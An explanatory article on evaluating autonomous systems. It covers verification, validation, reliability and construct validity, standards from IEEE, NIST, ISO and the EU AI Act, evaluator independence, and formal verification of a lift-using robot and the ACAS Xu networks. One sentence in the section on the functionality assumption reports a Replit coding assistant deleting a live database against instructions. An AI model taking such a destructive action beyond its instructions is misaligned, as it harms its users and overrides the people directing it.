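# How to evaluate whether autonomous systems perform their intended function

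## What it means for an autonomous system to do its job

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions, or makes decisions, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, software that decides benefit claims, and AI agents, which are programs built on language models that operate other software on a user's behalf. A system's intended function is what people build or buy it to do, for whom, and under which conditions. A system is effective to the degree that it performs this function in actual use.

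Someone who says that a system "works" may mean that it meets its specification, that it succeeds on test tasks, that it works where it is used, or that the people it is meant to serve are better off. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

### One robot, four claims

A hospital buys a robot to carry medicines from the basement pharmacy to the wards. A pharmacist loads its drawers, the robot drives itself along the corridors and takes the lift, and a nurse opens the right drawer with a badge.

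Suppose a hospital delivery robot's specification has 40 requirements, for example that it shall stop within 30 centimetres of an obstacle, keep its drawers locked unless someone presents a badge, and run for eight hours on its battery. Inspectors find that it meets all 40. This is verification, which NASA describes as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement. Real delivery robots come with similar figures. The one in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, a hospital study, travels at 2.0 metres a second and holds 75 litres in each box, but a buyer cannot tell from such figures whether the medicines arrive.

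The maker sets the robot 200 delivery tasks on a practice course with two floors, and it completes 150. Eighty of the tasks involve a lift whose doors shut after four seconds, and the robot misses the lift 50 times. The specification doesn't mention lift doors, so the robot can meet every requirement and still fail a quarter of its tasks. The engineers rewrite the software and run the course again, and the robot completes 196 of the 200 tasks.

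On the wards, the improved robot makes 500 trips in its first week and finishes 390 (78%) without help. On the other 110, it meets problems that the practice course did not include. Parked beds block it on 60 trips. On the other 50, it reaches the ward but waits until someone rings the pharmacy, because every nurse is with a patient.

Engineers would say that the ward lay partly outside the robot's operational domain, the set of conditions in which a system should work. The term comes from driving, where BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists geography, time of day and road features among the conditions. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when its conditions no longer hold, and then hand control back to a driver or reach a safe state by itself. If developers cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough within the stated conditions, they may have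 to restrict them. Restricting the conditions makes safety easier to show, but it can also leave the hospital with a robot that works as described and still cannot reach the cardiology ward at nine in the morning.

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, observed staff at a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot. Post-partum units fitted the robot into their routine. In medical units, where staff had little tolerance for interruptions and where traffic and clutter stopped the robot, it harmed the workflow and staff resisted it. This was fieldwork at one site, so it explains how the same technology can succeed on one ward and fail on another, but not how often either happens. More recently, Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, in *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, watched nurses for 53 hours at a US medical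 centre and listed 78 barriers to robots and other technology. They saw few robots in use, so most of these barriers are obstacles that a robot would probably meet there.

Suppose the hospital now clears its corridors and assigns a nurse on each shift to meet the robot, and unaided trips rise to 95%. Patients may still wait longer for their medicine. Porters used to take 30 minutes to bring medicines up and sort them into the ward cabinet, and a nurse gave them to patients 10 minutes later, for a total of 40 minutes. The robot arrives in 18 minutes, but nurses now have to sort the medicines between other jobs, and patients get them 25 minutes after the robot arrives, for a total of 43 minutes. Accuracy may improve, however. If porters took 6 doses in every 1,000 to the wrong ward and the robot takes 2, fewer doses go astray even though patients wait slightly longer.

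Validation means gathering objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a particular intended use. NASA says verification proves "the product was done right", while validation proves "the right product was done" and involves typical users in the intended environment. Validating the robot therefore has to cover its use on the ward and, if the hospital bought it to get medicines to patients faster, those 43 minutes as well.

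Medical researchers make a related distinction between efficacy, which is whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, and effectiveness, which is whether it works in practice (Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Tempering implementation optimism*). Results can differ because efficacy trials tend to select motivated participants and supervise delivery closely, while ordinary clinics have less time and uneven training. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues add that even effectiveness studies often bring extra staff or training that routine practice lacks. Similarly, a hospital pilot in which the maker's engineer follows the robot around the ward is closer to a test under ideal conditions than it looks.

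### Reliability, and what a score measures

A reliable system does its job repeatedly and over time. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts an engineering definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it more plainly as a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function".

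An average success rate can hide a lack of reliability. Two robots might each complete 90% of their deliveries to ten hospital wards, but robot A always reaches nine wards and never the tenth, while robot B fails unpredictably on one in ten trips to each ward. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish such cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with a measure of consistency. For each task, they take the share *p* of repeated runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over the tasks. Robot A scores 1, because every *p* is either 1 or 0, and robot B scores 0.8², or 0.64. The difference matters because the hospital can send a porter to the ward robot A never reaches, but someone has to check every delivery by robot B. A robot that never arrives anywhere also scores 1, so consistency is only one part of their account, alongside robustness to changed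 conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures do. They ran 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, though they acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow base.

A score can also measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is supposed to capture. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how far a test score supports claims about the thing tested. If the robot's brochure reports "delivery performance" but the figure counts arrivals at the nurses' station, the figure measures driving rather than delivery. The mismatch can be less obvious with language models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models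 on 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One score, BBQ-accuracy, is supposed to measure social bias, but it ranked the models more as reasoning tests did than as other bias tests did. A buyer who used it to pick the least biased model might just get one that reasons better.

### Effective at what, and compared with what

The robot's 43 minutes mean little without a comparison. They are slightly worse than the porters' 40, but would be a clear gain at night if the porters have gone home and a nurse needs an hour to fetch medicines in person. They would be a clear loss against an older pneumatic tube that takes six minutes. Calling a system "effective" always implies a comparison with a person, an older system or nothing at all, and reports do not always make a sound one. Georgadarellis and colleagues describe a pilot of Moxi, a hospital delivery robot, which found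 delivery four times faster than "anecdotal evidence provided by staff". The same pilot reported that Moxi had travelled 298 miles, which does not measure how well it made deliveries.

The word also needs a stated use and a tolerance for error. A 98% success rate over 500 trips a week means ten failures a week. Ten late boxes of vitamins are a nuisance, but a single blood thinner given to the wrong patient could kill someone. How much error a hospital can accept also depends on whether anyone checks the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that people may tolerate unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, but not from a system that acts on its own. They keep their safety score out of the overall average because an average can hide rare disasters.

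A system's function also depends on whose purpose counts. The robot's maker may describe its function as moving a load between two points without a collision. The hospital in the intravenous admixture study had a wider set of problems with manual delivery, including wrong pick-ups, too few delivery staff and poor traceability. Nurses may want fewer interruptions, patients want the medicine, and porters may want to keep their jobs. NIST notes that a developer may see a system's qualities differently from the organisation that deploys it. An evaluator who relies on the maker's description of the purpose favours the maker's view over the others, perhaps without noticing.

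An effective system can still do harm. A hospital robot could meet every delivery target but block the corridor when a resuscitation team needs to get through. Another might avoid hurting anyone by halting whenever a person comes within five metres, but make very few deliveries as a result. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and considers systems that are secure and transparent but inaccurate undesirable.

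### The functionality assumption

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that debates on AI ethics often failed to ask whether a product works, which would seem to be the first question. According to the paper, scholars and officials discussed fairness, explanation and misuse as though deployed systems did what their sellers claimed, a habit it calls the functionality assumption. Audits of hiring software, for example, mostly checked that protected groups met an 80% selection rate and rarely tested whether the software could identify good employees, so software that chose applicants at random could pass.

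The case for putting function first is partly practical. A product that doesn't work should not be on the market, and ordinary consumer protection law already covers it, so people need to weigh costs and benefits only for products that work. This argument is strongest for products that do nothing useful. It helps less with a robot that completes 95% of its trips, because people must still weigh its costs and benefits.

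The paper appeared in June 2022, drew on cases from 2012 to 2021, and called fears of losing control of very intelligent systems "extremely premature". The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, however, covers loss of control alongside unreliability as a risk from malfunctions, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Systems have become far more capable since 2022, but the paper's complaint about function still applies. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions.

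Raji and colleagues found function hard to define. Fitness for intended use fails as a definition because some intended uses are impossible. Matching the seller's claims is too weak, since the seller may promise less than the problem requires, and meeting everyone's expectations is so broad that it includes all of ethics. So they classified failures instead. From more than 800 entries in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, they kept 283 in which the technology itself had failed and sorted them by cause. The repository had grown to 2,249 records by June 2026, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), but it does not count systems that ran without trouble, so neither the classification nor that growth shows how often systems fail. Others have adopted the classification, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced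 AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted it.

### Ways of failing

A task can be conceptually or practically impossible. It is conceptually impossible when no plausible link connects the data to the thing predicted. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced that they could infer criminality from a face. The paper's example of a practically impossible task is predictive policing. Crime is real, but accurate records of where and when it happens do not exist, because victims report unevenly and police find more crime where they patrol more.

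Engineering failures come from choices made during development. The first kind is a design failure, such as the one that followed the discovery of cheating in UK English-language exams for foreign students. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for stand-ins and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, which would mean between about 340 and more than 10,000 wrong accusations, and the design gave innocent students little protection. The second kind is an implementation failure, in which a reasonable plan is badly carried out. Idaho built a formula for disability assistance from historical records so faulty that the state first had to discard two-thirds of them. The third kind is a missing safety feature. Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm in 2014 after finding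 that a wave of the hand could switch it off by accident.

Other failures appear only after deployment. Google's search engine, which used a language model, handled negation badly and answered a question about what to do during a seizure with advice on what *not* to do. The paper classifies this as a robustness failure. Adversaries can cause failures on purpose, for instance with 3D-printed masks that fool face recognition. Ordinary users can also cause them unintentionally, as when Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on images classed as "non-suitable", which made false matches more likely.

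The last family, communication failures, concerns what sellers tell buyers. Some sellers overstate a product's capabilities. ScaleFactor raised money on software that could supposedly replace accountants, while dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand. Other sellers misrepresent a product's capabilities, so it may do something well but not what the customer bought it for. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition service on members of the US Congress at its default setting, and it falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence before accepting a match. But its marketing had used 80% or 85%, the advice to use a higher threshold was deep in the manuals, and at least one police client said it had not known that the setting needed changing.

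## How standards bodies and laws define the criterion

Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union could disagree about which confidence setting made a fair test because no outside rule fixed how well face recognition had to work. Standards bodies and legislators have since written a good deal about the performance of autonomous systems. Most want evidence that a system suits its purpose, but almost none state how good it has to be, so the maker or the buyer still decides.

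### A duty to provide evidence

IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, states the criterion most plainly. Its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) sets out eight principles for autonomous and intelligent systems. The fourth is that creators and operators "shall provide evidence of the effectiveness and fitness for purpose" of their systems. IEEE reasons that people will not trust systems that nobody has shown to work in use, and that harm from a system can delay or prevent its adoption.

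The principle comes with seven recommendations for applying it. Creators should define valid measures of whether a system meets its objectives, follows standards and stays within risk tolerances. Users, safety certifiers and regulators should have easy access to the results. Creators should also explain how to interpret the results and how to respond to them, and operators should follow that advice as far as their circumstances warrant. For example, a hospital can do little with the knowledge that its delivery robot finishes 78% of trips without help unless the maker has explained whether that rate is normal for a first week or a reason to withdraw the robot.

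IEEE wants figures that come from a sample to account for sampling error, for instance with a confidence interval, the range of long-run rates that fit the data reasonably well. The hospital robot finished 390 of 500 trips, or 78%. If each trip is independent, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 82%. If the hospital had watched only 50 trips and seen 39 succeed, the rate would still be 78%, but the interval would run from about 67% to 89%. The hospital might keep a robot that succeeds 89% of the time but return one that succeeds 67% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because trips are not independent. For example, a bed parked in a corridor can stop several trips in a row.

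IEEE also recommends that creators design systems so that operators can pool measurements across many deployments, and gives the example of a single autonomous vehicle and a fleet of the same kind. Pooling matters most for rare events. Suppose a delivery robot runs into someone once in every 200,000 trips. A hospital whose robot makes 500 trips a week would have a collision about once every eight years and could learn almost nothing from its own records. A maker with 300 such robots in use would have records of about 39 collisions a year. But a pooled figure can hide a hospital where the robot does badly, and IEEE also recommends allowing for differences in the objectives and circumstances of each deployment.

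The last recommendation is that bodies such as IEEE and ISO, the international standards organisation, develop standards for measuring and reporting effectiveness. *Ethically Aligned Design* is guidance from volunteer contributors, not such a standard. The principle uses "shall", but the recommendations use "should", and the document carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position.

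### Effectiveness as a condition of trust

The law chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* applies the principle to courts, police and legislatures. It aims for "informed trust", which rests on a reasoned evaluation of accurate information about a system's effectiveness and its operators' competence. The chapter gives four conditions for this trust. The first is effectiveness, which means that sound empirical evidence should show the system is fit for its purpose. The second is competence, which means that creators should specify the skills operators need, and operators should have them. The third is accountability, which means that everyone from designer to evaluator should maintain clear lines of responsibility. The fourth is transparency, which means that people with a stake in the results should have access to suitable information about the system.

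The contributors wanted each of these conditions to be necessary and all of them together to be sufficient. Yet on the same page they allow that a well-established measure of effectiveness may provide most of the basis for trust in some applications, and that the other conditions "may not be necessary to establish trust". As written, the two statements contradict each other. The second seems closer to how people behave, since most airline passengers fly without knowing who is accountable for the autopilot.

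IEEE also uses "effective" in a broad sense. An effective system has to solve its target problem in the real world and remain practical once people count its side effects. The chapter's example is a herbicide, which must kill the weeds without harming other plants, the person spraying it or the wider environment. A hospital robot that delivers every dose but blocks the resuscitation team would perform its intended function, which is the narrower sense of "effective", but it wouldn't meet IEEE's definition. Anyone comparing two reports therefore needs to know which sense each uses. Even the broad sense excludes general measures of a system's autonomy or intelligence, because effectiveness always relates to a purpose.

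The chapter describes two ways to gather evidence. In a single-system validation, evaluators check an independent sample of the work a system has already done to find out whether the system was effective in that instance. In a multi-system evaluation, they compare several systems on the same task and data to find out whether systems of that kind can be effective at all. A law firm may need both, because a product that did well in a comparison can still do badly on the firm's own emails.

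The chapter's main case is the search for evidence in large collections of documents. Lawyers used to read every page, but by the 2000s the volume of email had made that far too expensive. By 2008 software could do much of the work, but lawyers hesitated to use it because they did not know whether they could defend the results in court. From 2006 NIST ran a series of studies, the TREC Legal Track, which measured recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. If a collection holds 1,000 relevant documents and the search finds 700, recall is 70%. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. If a search retrieves one irrelevant document for every two relevant ones, precision is 67%.

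Some systems reached 80% on both. In a follow-up study, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that two automated systems outperformed human reviewers. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge, drew on the study when he approved the use of such software. The evidence persuaded people partly because lawyers could understand the percentages and partly because it compared the software with human reviewers.

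Courts have no such agreement about software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a trial court could use a risk score in sentencing even though neither the court nor the defendant had seen how the software produced it. Measurement is also harder. A lawyer can read an email and decide whether it is relevant, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. IEEE's *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems*, a later article by members of the same initiative, points out that nobody knows the correct answer when a system predicts a future event, and that using the system can change what happens.

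### NIST's framework and what validation requires

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness, and presents "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. NIST takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management.

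That definition suits any product, but it depends on good requirements. If a hospital requires only that its robot move between floors without hitting anyone, evidence of safe movement validates the robot, even if patients wait longer for their medicine. IEEE asks whether the system solves the problem it is meant to address. A system that meets a poor list of requirements is less likely to pass this test, but the test is harder to apply because someone has to decide what the problem is.

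NIST is more specific about measurement. It says evaluators should always pair accuracy figures with a clearly defined, realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use, and should document how they tested. They may also report results separately for different segments of the data, which could show, for example, whether benefits software makes more errors on claims from self-employed people. Testing or monitoring often continues after deployment. But NIST sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the choice of measures and "the precise threshold values" to human judgment.

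NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline from July 2025, defines evaluation as the general activity of finding out how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is an evaluation method that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. Engineers often shorten test, evaluation, verification and validation to "TEVV", which can suggest four successive steps, but the outline treats them as a general activity, two kinds of it and one method. An evaluator validating a hospital robot, for example, can use both a test, such as running it around a practice course, and a method that isn't testing, such as interviewing nurses about it.

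A developer can verify a system against a specification without meeting the customer, but to validate it, they must know its use, its context and the organisation's needs. NIST notes that a model's developer understands it well but seldom knows how resellers and customers will use it, while customers know their own needs but lack the developer's technical insight. When a vendor claims to have "validated" a general-purpose model, the buyer should therefore ask which use it was validated for.

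The outline describes several limits of evaluation. Engineers generally cannot prove mathematically that a large model meets a specification, so many results will be probabilities. Results also go out of date as a system or its surroundings change, and some objectives, especially contested ethical ones, may never be fully measurable. Reducing a broad goal to a number can leave out part of the goal. For example, an organisation that measures "security" only on the model will miss weaknesses in the infrastructure around it. Keeping a goal such as user satisfaction broad and assessing it with a survey may capture more of what matters, but less precisely and reliably.

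This outline will take time to become a standard, if it ever does. NIST uses the term "zero draft" for a proposal that it gives to the private bodies that write standards. It plans to turn the outline into a full draft, revise it after comments and submit it to the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC group on AI. After that, NIST will have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline for TEVV, while a companion proposal on public documentation had reached a full draft. The TEVV text will not prescribe particular methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast.

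### The TEVV-Athlon

A week later NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a more practical document that describes how to design an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. A system goes through several "Events", as in a decathlon. These events and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

There are four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists as follows: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. A hospital might apply them to its delivery robot like this:

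1. The hospital states what it wants to find out, for instance whether patients get their medicine sooner without more doses going astray, and plans the evaluation around that.
2. It decides what to measure, such as minutes from pharmacy to patient and doses sent to the wrong ward, and designs the events that will supply the data, perhaps a run on a practice course and two weeks on a busy ward.
3. It runs the events and records the results.
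4. It works out what the results mean for its decision. A robot that reaches the ward in 18 minutes but leaves patients waiting 43 has not met the objective, however good its driving.

The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. The maker of the hospital robot rewrote its software to do well on the practice course, but the robot still struggled on the wards. According to Marks, a risk consultant, NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation and real-world testing alongside benchmarks. Marks would also ask what an evaluation was meant to find out, why the evaluators chose their measures, which assumptions affected the results and what the evaluators left untested.

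Marks regards the framework's flexibility as part of its value, which seems right for a hospital that wants to make a good purchase. The flexibility is less helpful to outsiders, because an organisation that writes its own objectives can write easy ones, and two hospitals that evaluate the same robot against different objectives may produce results that cannot be compared. The draft also sets no fixed result that a regulator could use to reject a system.

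NIST took comments on this initial draft until 6 October 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents separate draft guidance on testing language models. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the risk management framework, "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment.

Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that an executive order in September directed US agencies to write "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". NIST still evaluates real systems under the new name, and its page *SI measurement and evaluation* applies the term even to the agency's fingerprint identification tests in the late 1960s. According to the same page, NIST's evaluations have typically focused on accuracy and robustness, which is narrower than fitness for purpose.

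### International standards and European law

ISO and IEC, which covers electrical technology, jointly publish several documents on the quality and testing of AI. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) defines a quality model, a structured list of qualities that a buyer and a maker can specify and measure. It extends an older model for software, in which a program is functionally suitable if it covers the required tasks, gives correct results and helps users reach their goals. For AI, it adds qualities such as robustness and a person's ability to intervene.

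ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) offers guidelines on testing AI-based systems, including when nobody knows the correct output in advance. One technique, metamorphic testing, checks whether outputs relate to one another as they should. A tester may not know the shortest route through a hospital, but if a robot's planner returns a longer route after a new corridor opens than it did before, the planner has a fault.

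Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows only that an auditor approved the management system, though buyers can easily mistake it for evidence that a particular product works. Related standards include UL 4600 on the safety of autonomous products, ISO 21448 on the safety of road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment.

Unlike the standards, the European Union's AI Act (2024) is law. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider therefore cannot rely on a cautious manual if it promises something bolder in its advertising, as Amazon did with its lower confidence settings. The definition still covers only the provider's purpose, and a hospital or patient may want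 something else from the system.

The Act's main performance duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 9 requires providers to test such a system before it goes on the market, using measures and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose. Article 15 requires the system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it. The Act does not say what level is appropriate. A provider of benefits software might set a limit of 2% on the share of valid claims it wrongly rejects. Setting the limit before testing stops the provider from changing it after seeing the results, but does not ensure that the limit is acceptable to the people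 whose claims the software rejects.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to the high-risk uses it lists from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a provider needs to check whether that amendment has changed the original dates. A hospital delivery robot may fall outside the high-risk rules unless its AI is a safety component in a machine that needs third-party assessment.

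| Text | Status | Does it bind? | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design* | Guidance from 2019 | No | None |
| NIST, risk management framework 1.0 | Voluntary guidance, with a draft successor | No | None; organisations use their judgment |
| NIST, TEVV outline | Outline of a proposed standard | No | None |
| NIST, TEVV-Athlon | Initial public draft | No | None; organisations design their own assessments |
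| ISO/IEC 25059 and TR 29119-11 | Published documents | Only through a contract or a law | None |
| EU AI Act | Law, with staged dates | Yes, for high-risk systems | Providers set their own in advance |

Numerical limits are more common in older safety engineering. At its most demanding level, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires a continuously operating safety function to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Engineers can set such a limit because they can define a dangerous failure of a brake or a valve. Setting one for a system that summarises medical notes would be much harder, and a single accuracy threshold for all autonomous systems would make little sense.

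Voluntary texts can still gain force if buyers or insurers use them. IEEE recommends that governments write its four conditions into procurement requirements, especially for courts and police, and that regulators allow insurers to consider the conditions when writing policies. Similarly, a hospital could make payment for its robot depend on how long medicines take to reach patients.

### Who does the evaluating

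Binding rules do not guarantee an outside check. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU Act, providers assess their own compliance. IEEE finds it concerning when the only people who test a system have an interest in its success. It gives the example of probabilistic genotyping software, which helps to interpret DNA evidence. Courts have often admitted the software's results based on peer-reviewed articles in which only developers or crime laboratories reported findings, while defence teams could not inspect the software. Peer review is a weak substitute for independent testing, because reviewers judge whether an article's results are of interest and do not test the program exhaustively.

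Outside evaluators are useful because people can misjudge their own work through honest error as well as bias. In the 2011 round of the TREC legal studies, one team estimated that it had found 81% of the relevant documents for a task, but the organisers measured 56%.

NIST considers it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Its outline for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) lists assessor independence only as a topic for later guidance. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, defines independence much more precisely and distinguishes three kinds. Technical independence means that the evaluators did not develop the system and that they form their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation and choose what to examine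 and how. Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget. The standard associates the strictest arrangement, which combines all three, with systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

If a robot maker's sales department pays a university laboratory to run a trial in a hospital and chooses the quietest ward, the laboratory has technical independence but little managerial or financial independence. If the hospital pays and the laboratory chooses the ward, the result deserves more confidence, even with the same researchers and instruments.

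Leading AI companies have recently given outside evaluators more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors. They publish independently, each within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators did not build the models, which gives them much of the technical independence that IEEE 1012 describes. Their managerial independence is incomplete, because both companies can require redactions and OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope. The arrangements mainly concern safety, so a customer who wants to know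 whether a model will handle insurance claims well will need other evidence.

### How far practice complies

Evidence on ordinary practice is limited. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build autonomous systems or use a related method called model-based software engineering. The answers date from April to June 2019. Of the 129 people who started the survey, 110 had relevant experience, and far fewer reached the questions on testing.

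Only 32 people answered whether their project had specifically verified and validated its autonomous functions. About 18 said yes and 7 said no, while for another 7 the question did not apply. That is 56% of all the answers, or 72% if one leaves out the last group. Of 41 respondents, about 10 reported that their system had gone through certification. Another question asked which qualities the respondents' projects had checked:

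| Quality verified and validated | Approximate number out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Performance | 30 |
| Correctness | 28 |
| Robustness | 22 |
| Safety | 20 |
| Security | 4 |

The sample is small, so the 95% interval around 18 out of 32, calculated by the method that IEEE recommends, runs from about 39% to 73%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the researchers recruited through contacts, mailing lists and similar channels rather than drawing a random sample. A "no" may also come from a project that tested its system as a whole without testing the autonomous parts separately. Still, space was the largest field, at 40%, and 45% of those who rated their application said that a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. If many projects of this kind did skip specific checks, projects with less at stake may well have done so too.

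The survey is a better guide to 2019 than to today. Only 12% of the autonomous components that respondents described used machine learning, and Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues note that guidelines and standards for autonomous systems appeared several years after they collected the responses. They are now repeating the survey.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026, covers what developers publish about 30 AI agents. For 25 of the agents, developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Some of these developers may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private. That would not meet IEEE's recommendation that users and regulators can easily get the results, and customers could not tell those developers from ones that had done no testing.

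## Proofs and safety arguments

A delivery robot that completes 196 of 200 practice tasks may still do something dangerous on its next trip. Formal verification can cover cases nobody has tried. Engineers describe the system mathematically and prove that a stated property holds in every situation the description allows. A safety case is broader. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it draws on proofs, test results and other evidence.

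### A proof about a lift

To verify a system formally, engineers build a model of it and state the required property in a precise language. A program then checks whether the property holds in every case of the model, or the engineers derive the property using logical rules.

Suppose a hospital wants proof that its robot will never drive into an occupied lift. In the engineers' model, the robot is waiting, cleared to enter, or inside, and the lift is empty or occupied, which makes six combinations. The model also lists the possible moves. People can step in or out at any time. A waiting robot that sees an empty lift becomes cleared, and a cleared robot drives in. The engineers write the property as G ¬(enter ∧ occupied) in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The formula means that the robot never enters while the lift is occupied.

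A model checker, which is a program that explores every combination the system can reach, starts with a waiting robot and an empty lift and follows all the moves. It soon finds a counterexample:

1. The robot sees that the lift is empty and becomes cleared.
2. A passenger steps in.
3. The robot drives in.

A second look would shorten the gap between looking and moving but not remove it. The engineers instead choose a lift with a passenger door at the front and a service door at the back. The robot shuts the passenger door, then checks the lift, and enters from the back only if the lift is empty. If someone is inside, the robot reopens the passenger door and waits. Otherwise that door stays shut until the robot has left. The new model adds a fourth robot state, in which the robot has shut the door but not yet checked the lift, so there are eight combinations. The model checker finds that only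 six can be reached. In the other two, a passenger is in the lift while the robot is cleared to enter or inside, so within the model the robot never enters an occupied lift.

A robot with a flat battery would also satisfy this property. The hospital needs a second property, that the robot eventually gets into the lift. The model checker finds another counterexample, in which the robot sees a passenger every time it checks and never gets in. The engineers can prove the second property only if they assume that the robot keeps trying and eventually finds the lift empty. Even then, the property sets no deadline, so the robot could wait three hours for the lift and deliver a patient's nine o'clock medicine late.

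Models also grow quickly. Each added yes-or-no variable can double the number of combinations, so 30 of them allow about a billion.

### The ACAS Xu networks

A neural network that takes continuous measurements such as speed has too many possible inputs to check one by one, so verifying it requires another method. The best-known example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its rules filled a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

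*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) turned each property into a search for an input that would violate it. If no such input exists, the property holds. The search was hard because each network had 300 ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once each unit is assigned one of these two cases, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex puts off these choices by letting a trial solution temporarily break the ReLU rule and then repairing it. It splits the problem into two cases only when repairs to the same unit keep failing. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

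The team checked ten properties. They proved, for instance, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The check of another property timed out on 4 of 45 networks. For one network, the program found an input that produced advice inconsistent with the original table, and the team expected retraining to fix the error. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property had been written incorrectly.

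These properties concern one piece of advice at a time. In flight, the aircraft turns, the positions change, and a network issues new advice a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop. They started from every possible collision, defined as aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards to check whether any path to one began with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. To make the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They also assumed easy conditions for the networks, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and another aircraft that flew in a straight line.

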